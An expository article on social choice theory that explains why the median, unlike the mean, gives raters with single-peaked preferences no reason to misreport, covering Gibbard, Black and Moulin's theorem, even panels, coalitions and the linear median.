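# The median as a strategyproof way to aggregate ratings, and where it fails

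## Ratings, preferences over the final score, and the incentive to exaggerate

Grant panels, film sites and wine competitions all have to turn several people's ratings into one score. They usually use the mean, which is the sum of the ratings divided by the number of ratings. The main alternative is the median, the middle rating when all of them are sorted by size. Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual opinions into joint decisions, compares such rules partly by the incentives they create. A rater who cares about the final score may get closer to what he wants by misreporting his opinion. This almost always works under the mean, but it never works under the median if his preferences over the final score have a certain shape.

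Suppose five raters score an item from 0 to 10, and their honest opinions are 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 27/5 = 5.4, which the rater at 7 finds too low. If he reports 10 instead and the others don't change their ratings, the total rises to 30 and the mean to 6.0. By exaggerating, he moves the mean from 1.6 points below his honest opinion to 1.0 below it.

The other four raters have the same opportunity. Write *t* for the score a rater wants, *n* for the number of raters and *m* for the mean of everybody else's ratings. If he reports *r*, the overall mean is (*r* + (*n* − 1)*m*)/*n*. Setting this equal to *t* and solving gives the report that would land the mean exactly where he wants it:

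*r* = *t* + (*n* − 1)(*t* − *m*)

He should overstate his difference from the others, and by a factor that grows with the size of the panel. Where the formula points off the scale, the nearest end of the scale is the best he can do. For the five raters, each acting alone while the others stay honest, it gives:

| Honest rating | Mean of the other four | Report the formula asks for | Best report on the scale | Resulting mean |
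|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.25 | −15 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 5.75 | −3 | 0 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 15 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 27 | 10 | 5.6 |

Even the moderate rater at 5 gains by reporting 3, which brings the mean to exactly 5. A rater does best by reporting honestly only if he agrees with the average of the others, or if his opinion is already at the end of the scale towards which he would exaggerate. With 101 raters, someone who differs from the average of the others by a tenth of a point would have to exaggerate by ten points, the whole scale, to bring the mean to his own opinion. One rater in so large a panel can move the mean by less than a tenth of a point, so he may well not bother to exaggerate, but if he does, he has little reason to stop short of the extreme.

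If all five raters exaggerate this way, they can settle at reports of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, where no rater gains by changing only their own report. The mean is then 5.0, close to the honest 5.4, but four of the five ratings now show only which side the rater is on. The result is worse when the panel is lopsided. Suppose the honest ratings are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, with a mean of 5.0. The low rater drops to 0, the other four each go up to 7.5, and the mean settles at 6.0, which is exactly what the majority wanted, so the dissenter's opinion no longer affects the score.

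### The terms

The *aggregate score* is the single number that a rule computes from all the ratings of one item. In the example, it is 5.4 under the mean and 5 under the median. A rater's *honest rating* is what he believes the item deserves, which is 7 for the fourth rater. His *ideal score* is the aggregate score he would most like to see, which the literature calls his peak or top. In the example, each rater wants the aggregate score to match his opinion, so his honest rating and ideal score are the same. They can also differ, since a wine judge may think a friend's bottle deserves a 6 but hope its aggregate score is 9.

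A rater has a *single-peaked preference* if he has one ideal score and never prefers a score further from it to a closer one on the same side. If his ideal is 7, he likes 8 at least as much as 9, and 6 at least as much as 5. The definition doesn't restrict how he compares scores on opposite sides of his ideal. If he dreads overrating, he may prefer 4 to 8, even though 8 is closer to 7. Wanting the final score to be as close as possible to one's own rating is therefore only one kind of single-peaked preference, though it is the most natural.

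A *dominant strategy* is a report that is at least as good for the rater as any other, whatever the others report. If the rule is to publish the first rater's number and ignore the rest, reporting his ideal score is a dominant strategy for him. Under the mean, the rater whose ideal score is 7 has no dominant strategy, because his best report depends on what the others report, which he has to guess. Against honest ratings of 2, 4, 5 and 9, he should report 10. Against 8, 8, 8 and 9, he should report 2, which brings the mean down to 7.

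A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can get an outcome he prefers by reporting something other than the truth, whatever the others report. Majority voting between two options is the standard example, since a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. "The truth" here means the rater's preference, which for the median comes down to his ideal final score. So a strategyproof rule collects honest ratings only from raters whose ideal score is their honest rating. The wine judge who hopes for a final score of 9 reports his preference truthfully by writing 9, whatever his honest rating is.

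A rule is strategyproof only with respect to a particular set of preferences. Suppose rival fans rate a football club from 0 to 10, and each has single-peaked preferences with an ideal final score of either 0 or 10. A fan who wants 10 reports 10, and no other report would raise the mean further. The same reasoning applies to a fan who wants 0, so the mean is strategyproof for these raters. It is no longer strategyproof if one rater's ideal is 7, because that rater can sometimes bring the mean closer to 7 by reporting a different score. Strategyproofness is harder to achieve over a wider set of preferences, so the claim that the median is strategyproof is incomplete unless it specifies the set.

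### Why the preferences need a restriction

Two theorems from the 1970s show that no acceptable rule is strategyproof for every kind of rater.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved the more general theorem in 1973. It concerns what he called game forms, which are procedures without chance in which each participant chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. The actions can be rankings, ticks on a list or numbers from 0 to 10. A game form is *straightforward* if every participant has a dominant strategy, whatever their preferences. In the version Vlek (2009) gives in *Allan Gibbard*, the theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator. A dictator is a participant who can bring about any possible outcome by their own action, no matter what the others do.

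The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case in which people submit rankings. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently and published his proof in 1975. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states that any scheme that selects a single alternative from ranked ballots without using chance can be manipulated, is dictatorial, or allows at most two possible outcomes.

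The general theorem matters for ratings because it covers rules that take numbers as input, not only rankings. Five whole-number ratings between 0 and 10 can produce 51 different means and 11 different medians. Both rules therefore have more than three possible outcomes, and neither has a dictator, so both the mean and the median are open to manipulation if raters may have any preferences over the final score.

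Gibbard's proof uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that no method of merging individual rankings of three or more options can meet all of Arrow's conditions at once. To compare two outcomes of a straightforward game form, Gibbard supposes that everyone moves those two to the top of their preferences, keeping their own order between them, and checks which one the game form selects when all play their dominant strategies. Repeating this for every pair produces a collective ranking of all the outcomes. Gibbard showed that this ranking meets every one of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, so it must have a dictator, and that person is also a dictator for the original game form.

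The theorem does not apply when there are only two possible outcomes, where majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator. This exception does not cover an eleven-point scale. Gibbard's 1977 paper extends the analysis to procedures that turn ranked ballots into probabilities. Gibbard found that a strategyproof procedure of this kind must be a random mixture of schemes that each either depend on only one person's ballot or limit the result to a fixed pair of alternatives. One example is to draw a ballot at random and adopt its first choice. Gibbard called his examples "unattractive", which seems fair, since this one would be as likely to publish a 2 as a 9 when applied to the five ratings.

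The theorems are also easy to over-read. A rule counts as manipulable if one person could gain by misreporting in even a single logically possible situation, so the theorems rule out only a guarantee against manipulation. They don't show how often such situations arise, or whether people notice them or act on them. Vlek lists ignorance and integrity among the reasons a voter might not manipulate even where he could.

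The remaining option is to restrict the preferences that the rule has to handle. Unrestricted preferences include those of a rater who likes 3 best, 9 second and 5 least. Leaving ties aside, there are 39,916,800 ways to order the eleven scores from 0 to 10, and the theorems require a rule to work for all of them. Only 1,024 of these orderings are single-peaked. (To build one, start with the worst score, which has to be 0 or 10, and keep removing one of the two ends of what is left, which makes ten choices between two.) Few raters would recognise most of the excluded orderings as their own, so single-peakedness looks like a mild assumption for ratings. It is milder than for elections because scores already have an order, whereas the candidates in an election have to be put in a left-to-right order that fits all the voters at once.

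### Galton, Black and Moulin

The case for the median is older than this theory, and it began with a concern for equal authority rather than incentives. In February 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published a letter in *Nature* titled "One Vote, One Value". According to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, the letter asked how juries assessing damages and committees settling on a sum of money could draw one figure from their members' estimates while giving each member equal authority. Galton rejected the average because it gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness", a phrase Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*. Galton's crank may be sincere, but an exaggerated rating affects the mean in the same way as a sincere one, so the rater at 7 can raise the mean by writing down 10.

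A week later, Galton published *Vox Populi* (1907), which examined 787 legible entries from a weight-judging competition at a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors had paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The median guess was 1,207 lb, which was 9 lb, or 0.8 per cent, above the true weight of 1,198 lb. Galton preferred the median because a majority of the voters condemns every other estimate as too low or too high. In the running example, three of the five raters think the mean of 5.4 is too high, while only two think the median of 5 is too high and only two think it is too low.

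The ox competition is weaker evidence for the median than its fame suggests. In "The Ballot-Box", a further letter at the end of March, Galton (1907) gave the mean of the guesses as 1,197 lb, one pound from the true weight and much closer than the median. He defended the median on grounds other than accuracy, repeating the argument from majorities and adding that removing one estimate shifts the median by only half a place in the order, while in a small group it may shift the mean a great deal. The competition also did not test anyone's honesty, because the prizes went to the best individual guesses and nobody at the show had a reason to care about the median of all 787.

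The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preference curves in his 1948 paper *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*. He imagined a committee that puts every motion to a vote against every other. According to Vlek, in *Duncan Black*, his theorem is that if all members have single-peaked curves, the committee will adopt the median motion. If the five raters were such a committee, a score of 5 would beat 7 by three votes to two, with support from the raters at 2, 4 and 5. It would beat 4 by the same margin, with support from those at 5, 7 and 9, and no other score could defeat it. The theorem gave Galton's remark about majorities a formal basis, but it takes the members' preferences as known and doesn't address whether they would reveal them. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no voting procedure could make strategic voting pointless in every case,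 and Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved them essentially right in the 1970s. In 1980 Hervé Moulin connected this work to Black's with a theorem that describes the family of strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences, which includes the median.

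## Why the median makes the honest rating a best reply

If a panel has an odd number of raters, each rater faces an even number of ratings from the others. When sorted, these have two middle ratings, the lower *L* and the upper *U*. In the running example, the rater at 7 faces 2, 4, 5 and 9, so for him *L* is 4 and *U* is 5.

His own report *r* completes the panel. Half of the other ratings are at or below *L* and half are at or above *U*, so if he reports something between the two, his report is the middle rating. If he reports less than *L*, the middle rating is *L*, and if he reports more than *U*, it is *U*. In one line:

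aggregate score = median(*L*, *r*, *U*)

He can therefore bring about any score from *L* to *U* by reporting it, but no score outside that range. This range is his *attainable interval*, which much of the literature calls an option set. Only the other raters' ratings determine *L* and *U*.

Suppose he has single-peaked preferences with an ideal score of *t*. If *t* lies inside the interval, reporting *t* gives him exactly *t*. If *t* lies below *L*, reporting *t* gives him *L*, and every other score he could bring about is further from *t* on the same side, so he likes none of them better. If *t* lies above *U*, reporting *t* gives him *U*, which is the best he can get for the same reason. So no other report gets him a score he prefers. For example, the rater at 7 can reach only scores from 4 to 5, and by reporting 7 he gets 5.

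| Honest rating | Other four ratings | Attainable interval | Score if he is honest | Reports that give the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 5, 7, 9 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 4 | 2, 5, 7, 9 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 4 to 7 | 5 | 5 only |
| 7 | 2, 4, 5, 9 | 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 to 10 |
| 9 | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4 to 5 | 5 | 5 to 10 |

The argument works for any *L* and *U*, so the rater doesn't need to know them, whereas under the mean he had to guess the average of the other ratings to work out his best report. So reporting *t* is a dominant strategy under the median. Since this holds for every rater, the median is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences.

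A lemma in Weymark's *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011) helps explain why the honest rating is a best reply. If a rater with single-peaked preferences could pick any score from an interval, he would pick the median of three numbers: the two ends of the interval and his ideal score. The median rule computes the same median with his report in place of his ideal, so a rater who reports his ideal gets the score he would have picked.

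Arribillaga and Massó (2014) give another proof, which doesn't mention the interval, in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*. A rater whose ideal score is below the median can change the result only by reporting a score above it, and that can only push the result up, away from what he wants. In the example, only the raters at 2, 4 and 5 can raise the score, and only those at 5, 7 and 9 can lower it. The rater at 5 can do both, but he already has his ideal score. Balinski and Laraki (2006) count these opportunities to raise or lower the score in *A Theory of Measuring, Electing and Ranking*. An odd panel of *n* raters has at most *n* + 1 of them under the median (six here) but can have 2*n* under the mean (ten here), because every rater can then move the score both ways.

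*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) uses this observation to define strategyproofness. By changing his report, a rater below the result can only raise it or leave it unchanged, and a rater above it can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If a rater below the result could lower it, then under some single-peaked preference with its peak at his report, he would prefer the lower score and gain by misreporting. The mean fails the requirement because the rater at 7, who is above the result, can raise it from 5.4 to 6.0.

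### What the proof assumes

The proof shows only that a rater should report his ideal score, so the first premise is that his ideal score is his honest rating. Balinski and Laraki point out that a grade need not express what a judge likes, since he may dislike a wine and still grade it highly for its merits. But they also allow that a judge may try to steer the result for reasons unrelated to merit.

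The second premise is that his preference is single-peaked. The proof uses this when *t* falls outside the interval, since he gets *t* if it is inside. All the attainable scores are then on the same side of *t*, so he never has to compare a score that is too high with one that is too low, and it doesn't matter whether he minds overrating more than underrating. Balinski and Laraki call single-peakedness "a reasonable assumption for most judges who grade", though they also write that judges' actual aims are unknown and change from one competition to the next.

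Third, the rater cares only about this one number. A judge who also wants to stay close to his colleagues, or to stand out from them, has a reason to change his rating even when the change doesn't affect the score. So does a judge who cares how the wine ranks against other wines. A preference for honesty is harmless, since it gives him another reason to rate honestly.

Finally, the rule has to be a true median. Many competitions drop the highest and lowest ratings and average the rest, but raters still have an incentive to exaggerate. With the five honest ratings, this leaves 4, 5 and 7, with a mean of 5.33. If the rater at 7 reports 10, the organisers drop his rating instead of the 9. The remaining ratings are then 4, 5 and 9, with a mean of 6.0, so he gains even more than he did under the ordinary mean.

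The proof holds whatever the other raters report, so the honest rating is a best reply even if they are lying, careless or unable to say what they want.

### Even numbers of raters

With an even number of raters there are two middle ratings, and the usual convention is to average them. Galton recommended this in "One Vote, One Value", but Balinski and Laraki comment that he "erred in the even case". If the honest ratings are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the score is 5. The rater at 6 can raise it to 6 by reporting 10, which makes the middle ratings 4 and 8. Similarly, the rater at 4 can lower it to 4 by reporting 0, which makes the middle ratings 2 and 6.

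The proof fails for an even number of raters because the median is then the mean of the two middle ratings. The other raters have submitted an odd number of ratings, with a single middle rating *M*. As long as the last rater's report *r* lies between the two neighbours of *M*, the score is (*M* + *r*)/2. To get a score of *t*, he should report 2*t* − *M*, which is the formula for exaggerating under the mean with a panel of two. For the rater at 6, that gives 12 − 4 = 8, and anything above 8 does equally well. If all four raters exaggerate in this way, they can end up at 0, 0, 10 and 10, where nobody gains by changing only his own report. The score is 5 again, but each rating now shows only which side the rater took.

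How much the averaging matters depends on the gap between the ratings near the middle. On a film site with thousands of ratings, the gap is usually zero and the averaging does no harm, but on a panel of four the gap can be a full point.

We can fix this by deciding in advance to always take the lower of the two middle ratings, or always the upper one. The score is then once more the median of the rater's own report and two fixed numbers. With the lower middle rating, the score in the example is 4. The other ratings are 2, 4 and 8, so the attainable interval for the rater at 6 runs from 2 to 4, and he can't raise the score. The same argument covers any fixed position in the order, such as the third-lowest rating.

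Always taking the lower of the two middle ratings biases scores downwards a little, but Balinski and Laraki prefer this rule because it favours wines the judges agree on. If four judges all rate one wine 5 and rate another 2, 4, 6 and 8, the lower middle rating puts the first wine ahead by 5 to 4, whereas the upper one would put the second ahead by 6 to 5.

Someone who dislikes the bias can toss a coin between the two middle ratings, provided that the reports don't affect the odds. Honesty is a best reply whichever way the coin falls, so it is also a best reply before the toss. With a fair coin, the expected score is 5, the same as with averaging. Black's solution for committees, which Weymark mentions, was to let one member break ties. This amounts to counting that member's rating twice, which makes the total number of ratings odd. The organisers can also make the number odd by including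 a fixed ballot, which is a constant counted alongside the ratings.

### Coarse scales, ties and weights

The proof relies only on the order of the scores, so the scale doesn't have to be continuous, or even numerical. Weymark proves the underlying theorems for any set of at least two points on the number line. Jennings and colleagues give the example of the grades Great, Good, Average, Poor and Terrible, which have a median but no mean. The steps of the scale needn't be equal either. Balinski and Laraki consider a judge for whom the step from 98 to 99 matters five times as much as the step from 75 to 76. His preference is still single-peaked, so he should still report his ideal score.

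On a coarse scale, a rater's opinion may fall between two grades. Suppose he thinks a film deserves three and a half stars, but the site accepts only whole stars. He should report whichever of 3 and 4 he would prefer as the final score. If he is indifferent between them, either report is a best reply, because he doesn't mind which score he gets when his report decides between 3 and 4, and otherwise both reports lead to the same score.

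The proof still holds when ratings tie. If *L* and *U* are equal, the attainable interval is a single point and the rater has no influence on the median. This is usually the case on a busy site with a five-star scale, where the other raters' two middle ratings might both be 4.

Some panels give certain raters more weight. A weighted median repeats each rating as many times as its weight and takes the middle of the longer list. Suppose the rater at 7 has a weight of three and the others each have a weight of one. The list is 2, 4, 5, 7, 7, 7, 9 and the score is 7. His attainable interval has grown from [4, 5] to [2, 9], but the three cases apply as before, so he still has no reason to misreport. Jennings and colleagues extend their analysis to voters with different weights.

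The weights must be fixed independently of the ratings. If a site gives more weight to raters who have agreed with past scores, a rater who wants influence later has a reason to shift his current rating towards the median he expects. The median protects against false ratings from a given set of people, but not against fake accounts. A rater who opens two extra accounts gives himself a weight of three, and he can move the score towards the 7 he wants by honestly rating 7 from all three.

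### Coalitions

With the median, no group of raters can misreport so that *all* its members get a score they prefer. This is a stronger guarantee than safety against each rater acting alone, because a rule could provide that and still reward a group that coordinates its reports.

Suppose a group raises the median from its honest value *m* to something higher. With honest reports, more than half of the ratings were at or below *m*, and the median can rise above *m* only if at least one of these ratings does. So at least one member of the group had an ideal score at or below *m* and reported something above it. The change moved the median further from his ideal on the same side, so he hasn't gained. The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies to lowering the median.

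In the running example, the raters at 7 and 9 would both prefer a score of 7 to the current 5. They can get it only if one of the other three also reports 7 or more. The obvious one to ask is the rater at 5, but he already has the score he wants, so helping them would only make him worse off.

He might agree if they paid him or promised to support his favourite in the next round. Neither deal contradicts the proof, because a rater who accepts one cares about something other than this one score. Juries that rate many items in a row have many chances to make such deals, so this exception is probably more important in practice than one would expect from the theorem.

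Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2009), in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness*, note that with single-peaked preferences, every rule that is safe from manipulation by individuals is also safe from manipulation by groups, but that this is false for some other kinds of preferences.

The group result is more useful than the individual one in very large panels. *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) studies an idealised population so large that one person has no effect on the outcome. Every rule that treats people alike is then strategyproof for individuals, because nobody can change the outcome alone, but groups can still manipulate many of these rules, including the mean. Suppose a tenth of a site's users think an item deserves a 7 and the rest give it an average of 5. The mean is 5.2 if the tenth rate honestly. If they all switch to 10, it rises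 to 5.5, which is closer to the 7 they think the item deserves. If the median is 5, the same switch doesn't change it, because their ratings were already above it.

### One rater in a polarised group

People often recommend the median because it resists outliers, but that is a different property from strategyproofness. A rule resists outliers if a few odd ratings can't move the score far, whatever the reason for them. It is strategyproof if no rater can move the score *in the direction he wants* by misreporting. A rule can have either property without the other. Publishing the highest rating is strategyproof for single-peaked preferences, since nobody below the top can bring the score down and the person at the top gets his ideal, but a single eccentric rater can determine the result. Dropping the extremes and averaging the rest limits the damage from one eccentric but, as the rater at 7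 found, can be manipulated.

The median resists outliers in one sense. Even if two of five ratings are arbitrary, the median still lies within the range of the other three. This constrains it tightly when those three are close together, but hardly at all when they run from 0 to 10.

Suppose four raters have split into two camps and reported 0, 0, 10 and 10. Whatever the fifth rater reports, from 0 to 10, becomes the median. He gets the score he wants by reporting honestly, so the median is still strategyproof. But the score is now one person's opinion, and if a bad mood that day changed his rating, it changed the score by the same amount. Under the mean, he could only have moved the score between 4 and 6.

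Jennings and colleagues prove that under a strategyproof rule, changing one report never moves the score further than that report moved. In a polarised group the median can move that far, even when the panel is large. If 51 of 101 raters report 0 and the other 50 report 10, the median is 0. If one of the 51 changes his report to 10, the median jumps to 10, while the mean moves only from 4.95 to 5.05.

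Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. No single number describes a panel like that very well, although a mean of about 5 at least shows that the raters weren't all strongly negative. The median isn't the only strategyproof option. *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions* proposes dropping Balinski and Laraki's requirement that the score must rise whenever every rater raises his rating, and finds that strategyproof rules can then handle a polarised electorate better.

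### What weak dominance leaves open

Arribillaga and Massó describe truth-telling under a strategyproof rule as a *weakly* dominant strategy. The honest report is never worse than another, but it may often be no better. For the rater at 7, every report from 5 to 10 leads to the same score of 5, so he can exaggerate, or write 5 or 6 to look agreeable, without changing the result.

If he misreports, he risks being wrong about the others' ratings. Suppose they turn out to be 2, 4, 8 and 9, so that he can set the median anywhere from 4 to 8. His honest rating of 7 would make the median 7, while a 10 would make it 8 and a 5 would make it 5. With three or more raters, every misreport is worse than honesty for some set of ratings from the others and better for none. This is a good reason to be honest if he is unsure about the rest of the panel, but a weak one if he is fairly sure that his rating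 won't matter.

Strategyproofness removes the reward for misstating an opinion, but it doesn't give raters a reason to form a careful one. In a large panel, a rater can usually be fairly sure that his rating won't change the result. Hellwig puts the chance that one person can affect the outcome in a population of a million at around one in a thousand, if the rule treats everyone alike. Reading a grant proposal properly takes an afternoon, and if a rater skims it and writes down a plausible number instead, the final score will almost certainly be the same.

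Switching to the median also doesn't guarantee that raters who exaggerated under the mean will return to honest ratings. The five raters who had moved to 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10 could keep those reports. The score would be 5, the same as with honest reports, and none of them could gain by changing his own number. The exaggeration does no harm if the organiser only publishes the median, but it would badly mislead an organiser who used the individual ratings, for example to see how much the raters disagree.

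An equilibrium is a set of reports where no rater gains by changing only his own, and some equilibria are worse than the honest one. Suppose all five raters write 3, perhaps because the first one did and the rest could see it. Each rater faces four 3s, so his attainable interval contains only 3 and he can't change the median, even if all five think the item deserves an 8. The same holds for any other number, so with three or more raters every score on the scale is the result of some equilibrium.

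Such an equilibrium is fragile, though. Each rater's report can't do better than his honest one and might do worse, so even a slight chance that others will change their reports is a reason to be honest. A group can also leave the equilibrium together. If the raters whose honest ratings are 5, 7 and 9 return to them while the other two stay at 3, the median rises to 5 and all three gain. But each has to expect the others to switch, and a panel that hears the earlier scores read out before it votes may have little reason to expect that.

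## The other rules that share this property, and what the median gives up

Under several rules besides the median, a rater with single-peaked preferences should report his ideal score. These include taking the third-lowest rating, taking the highest, and, on an even panel, adding one fixed ballot to the ratings before taking the median. Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem shows that these are all versions of one rule, and that every strategyproof rule that treats raters alike is a version of it.

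### Moulin's theorem

Take a panel of *n* raters with single-peaked preferences, and a rule with two properties. It is *anonymous*, which means that the score stays the same if two raters swap their reports. It also depends only on the reported ideal scores, and not, for example, on whether a rater whose ideal is 7 would rather see a 4 or an 8. Moulin's theorem is that such a rule is strategyproof if and only if there are *n* + 1 fixed ballots *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ such that, for all ratings *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ,

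aggregate score = median(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ, *p*₀, …, *p*ₙ)

The organisers choose the fixed ballots before they see any ratings, and can place them anywhere on the scale, including several at the same point. The ratings and fixed ballots together make 2*n* + 1 numbers, which is always odd, so there is a single middle number even when the panel has an even number of members.

One half of the theorem follows from the proof for the plain median. For any one rater, the fixed ballots work just like other raters' scores. He still faces an even number of scores with two middle ones, *L* and *U*, so he still does best by reporting his ideal score.

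With five raters and a scale from 0 to 10, there are six fixed ballots. Different choices produce very different rules:

| Fixed ballots | What the rule does | Score for 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 | Takes the plain median | 5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | Takes the lowest rating | 2 |
| 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Takes the second-highest rating | 7 |
| 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 10 | Publishes 6 unless all five raters are on the same side of it | 6 |
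| 3, 3, 3, 8, 8, 8 | Takes the plain median but keeps it between 3 and 8 | 5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Always publishes 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the three ballots at 0 cancel the three at 10, which leaves the plain median. With an even number of raters, the number of fixed ballots is odd, so one is left over after the others cancel. Putting it at 0 gives the lower of the two middle ratings, and putting it at 10 gives the upper. It can also go in between. If the ratings are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the spare ballot is at 5, the score is 5, the same as averaging the two middle ratings, but the rater at 6 can no longer raise it by giving a higher rating.

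All these rules are equally safe when preferences are single-peaked, but Arribillaga and Massó show that the fixed ballots otherwise affect how open a rule is to manipulation. A rule is *efficient* if it never publishes a score when some other score would suit at least one rater better and no rater worse. With single-peaked preferences, a rule is efficient exactly when its score always lies between the lowest and the highest rating. The last two rules fail this test. If all five raters want a 9, the fifth rule publishes 8 and the sixth publishes 3. A rule in Moulin's family is efficient exactly when it has at least one fixed ballot at each end of the scale. Those two cancel, so Weymark describes the efficient rules as medians of the *n* ratings and only *n* − 1 fixed ballots. Because the ratings then outnumber the fixed ballots, any score that all the raters want is the median.

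The condition that the rule depends only on ideal scores excludes some anonymous, strategyproof rules. Arribillaga and Massó give an example that publishes 0 if at least as many raters prefer 0 to 10 as prefer 10 to 0, and otherwise publishes 10. This is a majority vote between two options, so it is anonymous and strategyproof, but two raters who both have an ideal of 5 may vote differently. Weymark proves that a strategyproof rule depends only on ideal scores exactly when the scores it can produce form an unbroken stretch of the scale. Organisers who ask each rater for a single number meet this condition automatically, because the rule can use only that number.

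### Finding a rule's fixed ballots

The harder half of the theorem is that no other rules qualify. The proof starts by working out what the fixed ballots must be. If *k* of the raters report the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom, the score depends only on *k*, because the rule is anonymous. We can call this score *p*ₖ. For the plain median with five raters, *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are 0, while *p*₃, *p*₄ and *p*₅ are 10.

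These *n* + 1 scores determine the score for every other set of ratings. Under a strategyproof rule, a rater who reports above the score cannot raise it by changing his report, and raising a report never lowers the score. He can therefore move his report to the top of the scale without changing the score, and a rater who reports below the score can likewise move his to the bottom.

Suppose some set of ratings produces a score *s* that nobody reported, with *k* raters above it. If those *k* raters move to the top and the others move to the bottom, the score is still *s*. By definition, that score is *p*ₖ, so *s* = *p*ₖ. The *k* ratings above *s* and the ballots from *p*ₖ to *p*ₙ make *n* + 1 numbers at or above *s*. The other *n* − *k* ratings and the ballots from *p*₀ to *p*ₖ make *n* + 1 numbers at or below it. In the combined list of 2*n* + 1 numbers, only the median has this property,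 so *s* is the median. If some raters did report *s*, moving them first to the bottom and then to the top shows that *s* lies between two of the fixed ballots, and a similar count gives the same result.

We can also use this to test any proposed rule by finding its fixed ballots from the extreme reports and checking whether it agrees with the median they define. The trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, fails this test. With five raters, its fixed ballots are 0, 0, 3.33, 6.67, 10 and 10. If it were strategyproof, it would always equal the median of the five ratings and those six numbers. In the running example, that median is 5, but the trimmed mean is 5.33.

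The rater at 7 is above the score, so under any rule in the family he could report 10 without changing the score. Under the trimmed mean, reporting 10 raises the score to 6. With an odd number of raters, heavier trimming makes the trimmed mean strategyproof only when it drops every rating except the middle one, which makes it the median.

### Unequal raters and symmetric preferences

Moulin's theorem has a second version, the min–max form, for panels that don't want to treat their members alike. The organisers assign a number to every possible group of raters, including the empty group, and a larger group never gets a higher number than a smaller group inside it. For each group, the rule takes the larger of the group's number and the highest rating in the group. The score is the smallest of these results. Five raters form 32 groups, so the organisers must choose 32 numbers instead of six.

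A group's number is the score that results when its members all report the bottom of the scale and everyone else reports the top. Suppose a chair and two colleagues want a rule that lowers the score only if the chair and at least one colleague agree. They assign 0 to every group that contains the chair and at least one colleague, and 10 to every other group. If the chair reports 4 and the colleagues report 6 and 9, the score is 6. The weighted median also has this form, with 0 for every group that holds more than half the total weight and 10 for the rest.

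Another way to look for more strategyproof rules is to assume more about raters' preferences. A rater who wants the score as close as possible to his own rating has a *symmetric* preference, so he minds a score two points too high exactly as much as one two points too low. If all raters are like this, a rule has to prevent manipulation under fewer possible preferences, so more rules might be strategyproof.

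In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010) worked out exactly which rules this adds. They are medians with fixed ballots, modified so that the result skips parts of the scale. Suppose a site accepts decimal ratings but publishes the median rounded to the nearest whole number. If a rater's 6.6 is the median, the site publishes 7, which is 0.4 from his ideal. He could get a 6 by reporting 6.4, but 6 is 0.6 from his ideal. Without symmetry the rule is not strategyproof, because a rater at 6.6 who minds overrating more than underrating might prefer the 6. The jump also has to come at the midpoint of the gap. If the site always rounded up, a rater whose 6.3 was the median would get a 7 and could do better by reporting 6.

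These extra rules are useful when some scores can't be published, but none of them is efficient on the full scale. If everyone wants 6.5, a rule that skips 6.5 can't choose it. Massó and Moreno de Barreda conclude that the anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rules are the same whether or not preferences are assumed to be symmetric. The mean is anonymous and efficient but isn't one of those rules, so it isn't strategyproof even with symmetric preferences.

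### Evenly spaced fixed ballots

If five raters report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, the mean is 4 and the median is 0, so the two dissenters have no influence on the median. If the organisers add fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the list becomes 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 10, and its median is 4, the same as the mean of the five original ratings.

In general, the *k*-th ballot sits *k*/*n* of the way up the scale. Jennings and colleagues call this rule the linear or uniform median. On a scale from 0 to 10, the score is also the highest number *y* for which at least *y*/10 of the raters gave *y* or more. In the example, two-fifths of the raters are at or above every number up to 10, so the score is two-fifths of 10, or 4.

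Jennings and colleagues call a rule *proportional* if it agrees with the mean whenever every rater gives either the lowest or the highest possible rating. They prove that the linear median is the only rule that is both proportional and strategyproof. A strategyproof rule's results on these extreme ratings determine its results on all others, so only one such rule can match the mean on all of them. They note that Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Vaughan had proved a similar result for dividing a budget, but with the additional assumptions that the rule is anonymous and continuous.

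The linear median is also much more stable than the plain median when a panel is polarised. In the panel of 101 raters that split 51 to 50, one change of mind moves the linear median only from 4.95 to 5.05, the same as the mean. As with the mean, no rater can move the linear median by more than 1/*n* of the scale. The results he can produce all lie between two neighbouring numbers in a list that includes all the fixed ballots.

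The mean always has the smallest total squared distance to the ratings, but it is not strategyproof, so no strategyproof rule can achieve the minimum every time. The second result of Jennings and colleagues is that if the ratings are independent and every point on the scale is equally likely, the linear median has a smaller total squared distance on average than any other strategyproof rule.

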